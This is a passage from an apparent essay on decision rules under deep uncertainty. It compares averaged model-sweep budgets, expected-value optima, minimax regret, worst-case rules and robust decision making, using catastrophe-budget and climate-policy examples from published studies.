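The insurer still had to choose how many models to use for each confidence level, and which level its stakes required. Those judgements are open to dispute, and so is the wider method. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), Bradley, Helgeson and Hill defend a related proposal for the IPCC's wording against a critique that recommended rejecting it. For a ministry facing a possible catastrophe, the stakes are always high, so the method will tend to call for a wide set of probabilities, which often includes some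 that favour spending and others that favour none.

### Checks on the range, the grouping and the flip point

Much of this dispute may not affect the budget. An analyst can check this with little work by halving or doubling each range and seeing whether the decision changes, as well as the share of zeros. In Jones's model, the ministry should spend something if the first dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm on average across the runs. That average is about $6 under his formulas and ranges. Halving the top of the risk range to 1% lowers it to about $3, so the ministry should still spend something, even though the share of zeros rises to 46%.

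Capping the effectiveness of spending at 0.5 instead of 0.99 lowers the average more, to about $2. Making both changes lowers it to about 98 cents, and the best single budget becomes zero. Some spending is therefore still justified after either change alone, but not after both. The effectiveness figure is worth more of the analyst's time than the probability of doom, which gets most of the public attention.

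Regrouping the models is another check. In the hurricane example, the modellers doubted one of the ten models because its builders had designed it for a different region. The insurer therefore raised the requirement for high confidence from eight models to nine. This did not change the $1,010 price, but an insurer that needed high confidence would have had to charge $1,160 instead of $1,110. In the three-world example, merging the two worlds with a best budget of zero raises the share of worlds that favour spending from a third to a half. Splitting "no danger" into "never dangerous" and "no longer dangerous" instead lowers it to a quarter. If relabelling changes a budget much, the budget depends too much on the labels and too little on evidence.

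The most useful check is to find the probability at which the decision changes. In the example, the first dollar prevents 10p dollars of harm on average, which is more than one dollar when p is above 10%. Advisers whose estimates of p range from 15% to 40% can therefore agree to spend something and discuss how much.

In general, the flip point is 1 divided by the harm the first dollar prevents in the world where spending works. With Jones's middle values, the first dollar prevents about $4.20 of harm, so the flip point is about 24%. This result depends on the assumed curve. The square-root curve has no flip point, since any p above zero justifies some spending.

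Whether the advisers' disagreement about p matters also depends on which budgets are available. Suppose the ministry can buy only the full programme of 23 or nothing, perhaps because half a sea wall is useless. The earlier table gives regrets of 67 for wrongly spending nothing and 23 for wrongly spending 23. The expected regrets are equal when 67p = 23(1 − p), which puts the flip point at about 26%. That falls inside the advisers' range of 15% to 40%, so whether the ministry spends anything now depends on whose estimate of p it uses.

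## With probabilities: optimising once instead of averaging the answers

If the advisers settle on a value for p, the probability that the danger is real and preventable, the ministry can use it to set a budget in two ways, which give different results. The mean of the optima is the average of the best budgets for each run, weighted by the run's probability. The expected-value optimum is the single budget that gives the best average result across all the runs. Jones's 8.1% of GDP is a mean of the optima, though it is easy to mistake for the expected-value optimum.

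In the three-world example, the best budget is 23 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean of the optima is 23p. The expected-value optimum comes from the stopping condition in the previous section, p × 10·e^(−x/10) = 1. Solving it for x gives

x = 10·ln(10p) if p is above 0.1, and x = 0 otherwise

The table compares the two. The net saving is the fall in expected total cost compared with spending nothing, in billions of dollars.

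| p | Mean of the optima | Expected-value optimum | Net saving, mean of the optima | Net saving, expected-value optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 33% | 7.7 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 18.4 | 20.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 |

Averaging the answers spends too much when p is below about 14% and too little when it is above that. At p = 50%, if a ministry stops at 11.5, the next dollar would have prevented an expected $1.58 of harm. At p = 5%, even the first dollar prevents only 50 cents of expected harm, so the best budget is zero, but the mean is above zero whenever at least one run recommends spending.

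Averaging the answers is only a small mistake in this example. At p = 50%, it saves 22.7, compared with 23.9 for the best budget, and the loss is never more than about 1.3 at any value of p. Total cost is nearly flat around its lowest point, and every dollar buys some protection if the danger is preventable, so a budget that is a few billion off does almost as well as the best one.

### When half a budget buys nothing

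Averaging does much worse if the remedy works only when fully funded. Suppose the remedy, such as a sea wall, costs 20 and saves 80 if the danger is real and preventable. Spending less than 20 saves nothing. The best budget is then 20 in the world where the danger is real and preventable, and 0 in the other two.

At p = 50%, the mean of the optima is 10. Spending 10 buys no protection in any world, so the ministry loses 10 for certain. Spending the full 20 prevents an expected 40 of harm, for a net expected gain of 20, and spending nothing breaks even. The averaged budget is the worst of the three, though it would probably look like a sensible compromise.

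For any p below 1, the mean budget of 20p is too small to buy the remedy, which costs 20. The expected-value rule is to spend 20 if 80p is more than 20, which means if p is above 25%, and otherwise to spend nothing.

An analyst who already has a sweep can find the expected-value optimum with little extra work by calculating the total cost of each candidate budget in every run, averaging those costs across the runs, and picking the budget with the lowest average. Fifty candidate budgets and 10 million runs require 500 million evaluations, which is easy for a formula like Jones's but infeasible for a slow climate model. A file containing only each run's best budget isn't enough, because the analyst needs the cost of every candidate budget in each run.

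### What an averaged sweep assumes about knowledge

Lemoine and Rudik (2017) point out in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* that in each run of a sweep, the imaginary policymaker knows the true inputs and chooses accordingly, so only the person running the model is unsure. Averaging those choices therefore describes a government that doesn't know the truth today but will learn it before it has to act. Cai (2025) similarly objects in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that the sweep takes no expectation inside the model, so it leaves out any dislike of uncertainty the decision-maker may have.

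The two methods sometimes agree. Suppose the next dollar's benefit falls by 5 cents for each billion spent, and the runs differ only in the first dollar's benefit. If the first dollar prevents $2.00 of harm in one run and $1.40 in another, and the runs are equally likely, the best budgets are $20 billion and $8 billion, with a mean of $14 billion. The average first-dollar benefit is $1.70, which also gives a best budget of $14 billion.

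If the second run instead starts at 80 cents, the straight line implies a budget of minus 4, which is impossible, so the best budget is zero. The mean of the optima is then 10, but the average line starts at $1.40 and its best budget is 8. The mean is too high because the negative budget was replaced with zero. Where the line is curved, as in the three-world example, the curvature can shift the mean the other way by a larger amount, so there is no rule of thumb for correcting an averaged budget.

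Lemoine and Rudik set out the conditions under which optimising once gives the same result as averaging the answers in a simple climate model. The policymaker must have no reason to adjust to events beyond what knowing the true input would imply, and no need to cut back now as a precaution against bad outcomes. They think the first condition is unlikely to hold. The second fails for most standard utility functions, including those in climate-economy models.

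### One budget for all of Jones's runs

Jones did not calculate an expected-value optimum for his sweep. The calculation below is new but uses his formulas and ranges. It fixes the time until the risk arrives at ten years, his middle value, because the same share of GDP adds up to a different amount of money over five years than over twenty.

Let s be the budget as a share of GDP. Under the formula Jones uses for satisfaction, the cost of the next dollar is 1/(1 − s)², which rises as people have less left to consume. The benefit of the next dollar is the willingness to pay multiplied by α·e^(−αs), where α is the effectiveness of spending. At the best single budget, the cost of the next dollar equals its average benefit across the runs.

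The initial risk, the removable share and the value of a life simply multiply the benefit. Since the runs draw them independently, only their averages matter:

1% × 50% × 122 years of income = 0.61 of a year's income

Effectiveness is different because it sits inside the exponential. Averaging α·e^(−αs) over Jones's range for ξ, from 0 to 0.99, gives very nearly 10.1/(1 + 10s)². So

1/(1 − s)² = 0.61 × 10.1/(1 + 10s)²

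Taking square roots gives (1 + 10s)/(1 − s) = 2.48, so s ≈ 0.119, or about 12% of GDP. The same model gives three different answers, depending on where we average.

| Method, with a ten-year horizon | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Best budget when every input takes its middle value | 15.8% |
| Mean of the optima (rough calculation) | about 9% |
| One budget for all the runs | about 12% |

The 15.8% is too high because it assumes a remedy of known, middling strength. In the sweep, the remedy is so strong in some runs that a small budget removes most of the risk, and so weak in others that more money hardly helps. In both cases, an extra dollar is worth less than it would be with a middling remedy. The 9% is too low because it gives runs with a best budget of zero the same weight as the others, although little is at stake in many of them. As in the three-world example, the choice of budget makes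 only a small difference. Under Jones's accounting, a budget of 12% is worth a net 0.194 of a year's income, compared with 0.187 for 9% and 0.184 for 15.8%.

### A problem with the units

A problem in Jones's accounting matters far more than the choice of average. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how much the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

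In the mid-range case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth about 122 years' income, that reduction is worth 0.4 of a year's income, about a quarter of its cost. Jones's rough estimate at the start of the paper spreads the cost over the years before the risk arrives, which suggests he intended the model to do so too.

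If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar prevents about 42 cents of harm at middle inputs, compared with $4.20 under the original condition. Averaged over the runs, it prevents about 58 cents. The best budget is therefore zero, both at middle inputs and as a single budget for all the runs. By a rough count, more than four runs in five would have a best budget of zero, up from a third. Jones's middle values would also no longer have a flip point, previously 24%, because the first dollar would not be worth spending even if the remedy were certain to work.

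Some spending is still justified under Jones's other assumptions. The best single budget is about 3% of GDP if one future generation is counted, and about 6% if the initial risk can be as high as 10%. Both are thousands of times what the world spends now, so anyone who accepts either assumption still has reason to favour spending much more. A 1% risk to people alive today does not justify such an increase unless the remedy is much stronger than Jones assumed. His sweep is still a good illustration of how a split arises, but it is a poor guide to the size of a budget until someone settles the accounting.

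### Averaged runs against a true optimum in climate models

For many years, economists estimated how uncertainty should change climate policy by solving a model separately for each set of assumptions and averaging the answers. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, tested this method by rebuilding DICE so that the policymaker faces uncertainty about climate damages in every period. They compared the best policy in that model with the average of runs that settle the damages before the first period. The average got the size of uncertainty's effect wrong and could even get its direction wrong, so that uncertainty seemed to call for a stricter policy when it called for a looser one, or the reverse.

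Averaging the runs could also produce contradictory recommendations. Crost and Traeger report that the average implied cutting a larger share of emissions but spending less money on the cuts. Lemoine and Rudik's review reports the reverse, with smaller cuts and higher spending.

A simple calculation shows how averaging can produce such a result. In models like DICE, the cost of cutting emissions rises roughly with the 2.6th power of the share cut. Suppose climate damages are equally likely to be half or one and a half times the middle estimate, and the benefit of each tonne cut is proportional to the damages. The best cuts are then 65% and 129% of the middle-case cut, which average 97%. The spending needed is 32% and 193% of the middle-case amount, which averages 113%. Averaging the two runs therefore gives slightly smaller cuts and 13% more spending, a combination that no actual plan could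 achieve. Lemoine and Rudik report a result in the same direction.

Averaging did better in an earlier working paper, *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Crost and Traeger, 2010), which plotted the averaged path beside the properly optimised one, mostly with climate sensitivity as the unknown, and found the two surprisingly close. The averaged path still described a future that could not happen, because for the first part of the century it combined a higher temperature with lower damage than the optimised path.

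The same paper shows that uncertainty can justify either more or less government action. In DICE, damage depends on a multiplier and on the power to which the formula raises the temperature. Crost and Traeger made each uncertain in turn, choosing spreads that gave similar ranges of losses at 3°C of warming (roughly 1.4% to 3.7% of GDP in one case and 1.7% to 3.8% in the other). Uncertainty about the multiplier lowered the best carbon tax, while uncertainty about the power raised it significantly. An analyst who reports that uncertainty justifies a bigger budget should therefore say which input is uncertain and where it enters the formula.

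### Thirty-one climate models and one plan

*Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty* (Römer, Huang and Römer, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of separate plans with a single plan. CMIP6 is an international project in which research centres run their large climate models on the same scenarios. The models disagree substantially about future warming and are far too slow to use in a search for the best policy. Römer and colleagues therefore fitted an emulator, a fast statistical approximation, to each of 31 models. They trained the emulators on two of the project's experiments, checked them against others, and combined each one with the economic half of DICE.

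One study took each of 31 climate models in turn as the truth and found that the date from which the world should cut all its emissions ranged from 2050 to 2120. It then calculated the single plan with the highest expected welfare if all 31 models were equally likely. That plan cuts all emissions from 2075 onwards, although only 30% of the models' individual plans do so by then.

The average of the 31 separate plans stays close to the single plan in the early decades and falls behind it later. This is partly because cuts in this model are capped at 100% of emissions, so the average reaches 100% only when the last plan does, in 2120. The cap distorts the average much as the limit at zero does in Jones's sweep. The single plan is also stricter because very hot outcomes do disproportionate harm, so the models that predict them count for more than their share of the 31.

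When Römer and colleagues gave more weight to models that had matched measured temperatures between 1900 and 2014, the average projected warming and the spread both fell, and the best plan cut emissions less. They don't claim that these weights are better. The climate varies naturally, so how well a model matches the historical record can depend partly on chance.

Römer and colleagues also let the planner distrust the weights. The planner considers other weightings that make the chosen plan look worse, with a penalty for straying far from the original. The smaller the penalty, the more weight the planner gives the hottest models. With equal starting weights and the smallest penalty they tried, the best emissions cut in 2020 was more than 10% higher than in the standard case, and the date for cutting all emissions moved from 2075 to 2060. With weights based on past performance, only the smallest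 penalty had a strong effect, because the hottest models had little weight to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a well-founded estimate of the right penalty.

The results also depend on the assumed damage from warming, which the main analysis puts at about 6.7% of output for 3°C. With the lower estimate used in recent versions of DICE, about 2.2%, no model's optimal plan eliminated emissions before 2090. The lower estimate delayed the earliest date for reaching zero by 40 years, while using one plan instead of 31 mostly changed the later decades. The planner also fixes the whole path in 2020 and never revises it. Römer and colleagues give two reasons for this: revising the path would take more computation, and a few decades of temperature data would do little to show which model is right.

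Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, varied population and economic growth, damages and the cost of cutting emissions as well as the climate, combining published versions of each into 100 models. With equal weights on the models, the single plan with the highest expected welfare reaches zero emissions in the late 2070s. About 30% of the plans optimised for each model separately don't reach zero until after 2100. The agreement with Römer and colleagues' date is encouraging, but both groups gave every model equal weight, and a different collection of models could shift the date.

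### Where averaging the runs is right

Averaging the value of one more unit of spending is correct when the project is small. In the three-world example, the first dollar prevents $5 of harm on average when p is 50%. Suppose a town proposes a $1 million scheme that works as well as any other early spending. The scheme is too small to change that average, so its expected benefit is $5 million and the ministry should approve it.

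A ministry that kept using $5 for every later proposal would never stop approving them. The average benefit of the next dollar falls to about $1 once the ministry has spent $16 billion, so it needs to recalculate the figure as the programme grows.

A single regulation barely changes world emissions, so US agencies relied on this reasoning when they averaged several models' estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the value of avoiding one more tonne of emissions. Lemoine and Rudik note that this value is defined for a given path of emissions. Every run should therefore use the same path. If each run uses its own best path, the average mixes the value of a tonne under different policies that cannot all be in place at once.

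A plain average can also be slightly too low. Römer and colleagues found that the average of the 31 separate carbon costs was always a little below the carbon cost from the single plan, and they attribute the gap to risk aversion. A dollar of avoided damage is worth more to people whom warming has made poorer, so the analyst should give extra weight to the runs in which people are worst off.

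## Choosing without probabilities: worst-case and regret rules

All the budgets in the previous section depended on p, the probability that the danger is real and preventable. Advisers who can't agree on p can still list the futures they think possible and work out what each budget would cost in each one. The worst-case rule and minimax regret require only this information.

### The rules and the case for each

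Let C(x, s) be the total cost of budget x if future s comes true. Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the ministry finds the highest cost each budget could lead to and takes the budget for which that figure is lowest:

choose x to minimise the largest C(x, s) across all s

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule in the 1940s. According to Manski's *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), Wald thought it generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. The rule also guarantees that the outcome will be no worse than a figure the ministry has seen in advance, which matters if some losses are too big to recover from.

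Leonard Savage called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic" and warned that someone who followed it might not change their mind however much evidence they saw. For example, if two medical treatments would both fail completely in the worst case, choosing between them makes no difference in that case, so a doctor who considers only that case has no reason to read the trial results.

Minimax regret avoids this, because a future in which every choice does equally badly has no regret. Regret, as before, is a budget's extra cost over the best budget for the same future, and the rule is:

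choose x to minimise the largest regret(x, s) across all s

Manski, the most persistent advocate of the minimax-regret rule, points out that in common trial designs it comes close to picking whichever treatment did best. He mainly argues that the largest regret measures how far a decision could fall short because the decision-maker didn't know the truth. A budget with a small largest regret therefore does nearly as well as the best budget in every future considered.

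Ambiguity aversion covers the ground between these rules and expected value. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which judges each budget by the least favourable probability in a set, becomes:

choose x to minimise the largest average cost across all probabilities in the set

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms, as Savage had derived expected value. Savage's theory implies that if we prefer one option to another, we should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every future. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares this weaker condition with the axioms behind regret. Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume that people like to hedge. Someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails with an untested coin may prefer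 half a bet on each, which pays the same however the coin lands. If the set contains every possible probability, their rule becomes the worst-case rule.

### Applying the rules to the three worlds

Suppose the danger is either preventable or absent. The ministry pays its budget x in both cases, and also bears the remaining harm if the danger is real. The preventable danger is therefore the worst case for every budget, so the worst-case rule gives 23, the best budget for that case.

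Now suppose the danger is certainly real but the remedy may not work. For any budget x, the worst case is that the remedy fails and the total cost is 100 + x. That total is lowest when the ministry spends nothing, so the worst-case rule sets the budget at 0.

For minimax regret, the difference between the two kinds of zero doesn't matter. With no danger or no remedy, the best budget is 0 and the regret of spending x is x. With a preventable danger, the regret is x + 100·e^(−x/10) − 33, because 33 is the lowest total cost in that world. As the budget rises from 0 to 23, the regret from waste grows and the regret from too little protection shrinks. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

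x = x + 100·e^(−x/10) − 33

The x on each side cancels, which leaves 100·e^(−x/10) = 33, so x = 10·ln(100/33) ≈ 11.1.

| Worlds on the list | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Expected value, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable danger, no danger | 23 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| Preventable danger, no remedy | 0 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| All three | 0 | 11.1 | 12.0 |

A ministry that spends 11.1 ends up 11.1 worse off than it could have been in every world. It could have ended up 23 worse off with the full budget, or 67 worse off with none. In hindsight, its budget will always turn out to have been the wrong one. (The regret in each world is also what the ministry would have gained by knowing in advance that it was in that world, which links the rule to the value of information.)

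Cai describes minimax regret as less conservative than the worst-case rule. In the example, it halves the worst-case budget if the doubt is about the danger, but raises it from zero to 11.1 if the doubt is about the remedy.

An expected-value ministry would also spend 11.1 if it thought p was about 30%, so a minister can quickly check the rule against whatever evidence exists. If there were good reason to think p is 5%, spending 11.1 would cost society 7.7 more on average than spending nothing. Advisers who can agree on a range for p can minimise the largest average regret over that range. For any range that includes 30%, such as the 15% to 40% in the earlier example, the budget is still 11.1. For a range of 40% to 60%, it rises to about 14.

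Minimax regret does not always lead to a compromise. The sea wall costs 20, saves 80 and does nothing until it is complete. The largest regret is 60 for spending nothing, 70 for building half the wall and 20 for building all of it, so the ministry builds the whole wall. Averaging the best budgets at p = 50% gave the ministry only enough money for half the wall.

The worst-case rule gives a budget of essentially zero when applied to Jones's 10 million runs. His ranges include a remedy that does nothing, and the worst run for any budget combines the highest risk with such a remedy. Nearly two-thirds of the runs favour spending at least 1% of GDP, but they don't affect the result.

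### Climate deniers and mainstream science in one model

*The agnostic's response to climate deniers* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2019) applies all these rules to a real split, using two versions of DICE. In the science version, carbon emissions warm the planet in the usual way. In the deniers' version, future industrial emissions have no effect on the climate, and warming peaks at 1.3°C whatever anyone does. Both versions have the same economy, discount rate and damage from a given amount of warming.

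Their 2017 working paper gives the payoffs from setting no carbon price and from setting the price that would be best if the scientists are right. The table shows welfare as a percentage of one year's world GDP, relative to the outcome when the scientists are right and nobody prices carbon.

| Who is right | Price carbon | Don't price carbon | Regret of pricing | Regret of not pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
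| Scientists | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Deniers | 34 | 41 | 7 | 0 |

If π is the chance that the deniers are right, pricing carbon has the higher expected value when 17(1 − π) > 7π, that is, when π is below about 70%. Minimax regret also favours pricing, because the largest regret from pricing is 7, compared with 17 from not pricing.

When the planner can choose any price, a 10% chance that the deniers are right lowers the 2020 price from $21 to $19 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or from $91 to $84 with a much lower discount rate for public decisions. Van der Ploeg and Rezai conclude that remaining scientific doubt leaves climate policy essentially unchanged. That is fair for a 10% doubt, but the price falls almost linearly as the doubt grows. At 50%, the $21 price drops to $10.80, and peak warming rises from about 3.4°C to 4.2°C. The price reaches zero only when the planner is certain that the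 deniers are right, because the first emissions cuts in DICE cost almost nothing.

The working paper also uses a survey in which 97% of climate specialists and 58% of the American public said that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Treating those shares as probabilities gives a 2020 price of $20.50 or $12.50, respectively, but the share of people who hold a view is no better as a probability than the share of model runs that give a budget of zero.

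For ambiguity aversion, van der Ploeg and Rezai use the smooth version, with a coefficient A that measures how strongly the planner dislikes not knowing which version is right. If W_S and W_D are welfare in the science and deniers' versions, the planner maximises

(1 − π)·W_S^(1−A)/(1−A) + π·W_D^(1−A)/(1−A)

When the ambiguity-aversion coefficient A is 0, this rule maximizes expected value, and as A grows without limit it approaches the worst-case rule. In between, the planner acts as if the deniers were less likely to be right. At A = 800, a 50% chance that they are right counts as about 20%. A has to be that large to matter because total welfare in the model is worth about 105 years of current GDP, and the two versions differ by less than half a year's worth. A coefficient of 10 would change almost nothing, so this part of the analysis adds little support for a high carbon price unless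 the planner is extraordinarily averse to ambiguity.

The worst-case rule also favours pricing carbon, but only because people are better off in the deniers' world under either policy, which makes the science version the worst case. Suppose the rival view were instead that natural causes will warm the planet by 7°C whatever we do. If pricing carbon still cost 7, welfare in that world would be −7 with a carbon price and 0 without one, and the worst-case rule would favour not pricing. Minimax regret would still favour pricing, because the largest regret would still be 7 with a carbon price and 17 without one.

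The current American dispute involves both kinds of doubt. Manski (2026) examines it in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, using a report that five contrarian scientists wrote for the US Department of Energy in 2025. They accepted that the planet is warming but argued that the damage might be smaller than economists commonly believe. They also expected US policy to have "undetectably small direct impacts on the global climate". A worst-case planner can add a future with smaller damage without changing policy, but would stop cutting emissions after adding one in which the damage is severe and US cuts achieve nothing.

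### Regret across climate models and discount rates

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad applied minimax regret to a larger problem in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to get 42 possible futures. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each future and added a policy of no cuts, for a total of 43 policies. They calculated the regret of each policy in each future as a percentage of the present value of future world GDP.

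With middle values for damages and the cost of emissions cuts, the policy that minimizes the largest regret is the one that is best under IPSL, a fairly sensitive French climate model, and a 2% discount rate. The table uses IPSL throughout and varies the discount rate.

| Discount rate behind the policy | Largest regret, % of discounted future GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.27 |
| 3% | 0.92 |
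| 5% | 2.85 |
| 7% | 5.13 |
| No cuts at all | 44.2 |

The discount rate is low because doing nothing loses far more GDP, relative to the best policy, at a low rate than at a high one. In one of the models, doing nothing costs 42% of discounted future GDP at a 1% rate, compared with 3.5% under the best policy. At a 5% rate the figures are 0.79% and 0.51%. Like the budget of 11.1, the winning policy balances the regret from spending too little against the regret from spending too much. Its regret is 0.273 if the right rate is 1% and climate sensitivity is the highest in any of the models, and 0.270 if the right rate is 4% and sensitivity is the lowest.

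DeCanio and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine combinations of damages and costs. The 2% rate ranked first in all nine, and peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven.

They also offer the rule as a way to settle moral disagreement. If people disagree about how much future generations matter, minimax regret limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's own standard, here to 0.27% of discounted GDP. That seems a fair compromise, but it depends on the unit used to measure regret. Discounted future GDP is much larger at a 1% discount rate than at 7%, so measuring regret in dollars would give more influence to people who favour a low rate. Manski acknowledges that the model leaves out other uncertainties, including the path of emissions without any policy, and ignores how losses fall on different people.

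Rennels and colleagues applied minimax regret to their 100 combined models and got a policy that reaches zero emissions in 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the single plan with equal weights. On average, emitting 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently lowers economic growth.

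Minimising the average regret instead of the largest still gave a date of 2050, which is puzzling. Average regret is a figure that is the same for every policy, minus the policy's average welfare, so the policy with the lowest average regret should be the single plan with equal weights, which has the highest average welfare. The gap must come from the units used to compare losses or from the limited list of 100 candidate policies. Some of the 30 years may therefore have nothing to do with the regret rule.

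### Which futures are on the list

Both rules ignore how likely each future on the list is. Suppose an adviser adds a second preventable danger to the example, with an expected cost of 1,000 instead of 100, so that the list contains no danger, the original danger and the new one. The worst-case budget rises from 23 to 46, and the minimax-regret budget from 11 to 29. A ministry that used expected value and put 30% on the original danger and 1% on the new one would raise its budget only from 11 to about 14.

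The climate results have the same weakness. In the regret table that DeCanio and colleagues published for their middle case, removing the 1% discount rate from the list changes the regret-minimising rate from 2% to 3%. In van der Ploeg and Rezai's working paper, a wider comparison with uncertain growth and damages gives a more ambitious regret-minimising carbon price if the deniers' worlds are left off the list.

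Defenders can reply that expected value also needs a list of possible futures, plus a probability for each. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule also have an advantage over equal weighting, because listing the same future twice doesn't change the budgets they recommend. Splitting "no danger" into two worlds lowers the equal-weighting budget but leaves the budget of 11.1 unchanged.

Dominitz and Manski (2026) offer a more direct reply in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They let the decision-maker give each future a degree of membership between 0 and 1, expressing how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. The ministry multiplies each regret by the membership of its future and chooses the budget that makes the largest result as small as possible. In the example, giving the tenfold danger a membership of a tenth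 lowers the budget from 29 to about 16. At a hundredth, the budget goes back to 11.1.

Dominitz and Manski's method can also handle a "none of the above" future, where nobody can list the costs but a planner may be able to put bounds on how much worse one policy would do than another. If surprises would probably hurt slow emissions cuts more than fast ones, giving the unknown future a large enough membership shifts the choice towards fast cuts. They see this as a way to make the precautionary principle precise.

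Dominitz and Manski found that the same weighting often fails for the worst-case rule. Giving a future more weight can move the choice away from the option that is best in that future, which defeats the purpose. Even for the regret rule, someone has to supply the memberships, and in the example, changing a membership from a tenth to a hundredth changes the result by $5 billion. They plan to study whether real decision-makers find the numbers useful.

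### When a new option changes the ranking

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection to minimax regret in 1954, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the ministry is deciding between budgets of 10 and 20, and the danger is either preventable or absent.

| Budget | Regret if preventable | Regret if no danger | Largest regret |
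|---|---|---|---|
| *Only 10 and 20 on offer* | | | |
| 10 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| *0 also on offer* | | | |
| 0 | 66.5 | 0 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With two options, the ministry spends 20. When someone adds a third option of spending nothing, the ministry spends 10, even though it does not intend to choose that option.

This gives lobbyists an opening. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is cheapest in at least one future can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a new option with suitable costs. Suppose a lobbyist who wants no spending proposes a scheme that gains society 100 if there is no danger and costs it 300 if there is. The scheme's largest regret is about 266, so the ministry rejects it. But every other option now has a regret of at least 100 if there is no danger,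 and spending nothing has the smallest.

The worst-case rule avoids this problem, because a budget's worst cost doesn't depend on which other budgets are available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, under some further conditions, any rule that avoids the problem and ignores duplicate futures must judge each option only by its best and worst results. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) takes this as a strong argument for such rules. But they would treat two budgets with the same best and worst results as equal, even if one did better in all the other futures.

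Manski replies to Chernoff that the reversal matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every future and better in some, so the reversal never leads to a plainly inferior choice. In the example, neither 10 nor 20 is plainly inferior, so a minister can't use this argument to decide which to defend in public.

A better reply is that, if spending nothing was possible all along, leaving it out understated what a budget of 20 would waste in a future without danger. The ministry should therefore consider every feasible budget from zero upwards, which gives 11.1. Adding a clearly inferior option after that does not change the result. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers change their minds because a shop adds a worse product to the shelf. Only an option that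 would be the best one in some future can change the result, so the ministry needs to check the feasibility and costs of those options.

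## Robust decision making: testing budgets against many futures

In robust decision making (RDM), the analyst runs each candidate budget through many futures, finds the conditions under which it does badly, and uses those conditions to improve it. The analyst considers how a budget does in all of those futures, whereas the worst-case rule and minimax regret rate it only by the one in which it does worst.

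Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) in the 1990s, after arguments about whether military simulations that nobody could check against reality were useful for planning. Most decision analysis starts by getting advisers to agree on how likely each future is, then works out the best plan. RDM starts with the plans and works out what someone would have to believe to prefer one of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the models are not meant to describe a best-estimate future. Advisers may therefore agree on a budget even if they never agree on a probability.

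### Running every budget in every future

The analyst begins by listing the plans, the uncertain inputs, the model that connects them, and the measures of success. In the ministry's example, the plans are budgets of $0, $11 billion, $16 billion and $23 billion. The last three are roughly the minimax-regret budget, the expected-value budget at even odds, and the best budget for a fully preventable danger.

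The uncertain input is now the preventable loss, H, which can be 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. That makes eleven futures in place of three worlds. A preventable loss of 0 covers both "no danger" and "no remedy", which have the same regrets. The model is the old formula with H in place of 100:

total cost = x + H·e^(−x/10)

The measure is regret. The table shows all 44 runs.

| Preventable loss | Best budget | Regret at 0 | Regret at 11 | Regret at 16 | Regret at 23 |
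|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 13.9 | 16.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 16.1 | 23.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 17.9 | 32.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 19.5 | 40.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 20.8 | 49.2 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 22.0 | 58.0 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
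| 100 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The ministry also has to decide how much regret it will tolerate. If the limit is 10, a budget of 0 passes in 4 futures, a budget of 11 in 9, a budget of 16 in 10 and a budget of 23 in 9. The budget of 16 fails only when there is nothing to prevent, so it looks like the robust choice.

### How much the tolerance decides

The result changes if the ministry is slightly more relaxed.

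| Regret tolerated | Budget 0 passes in | Budget 11 | Budget 16 | Budget 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
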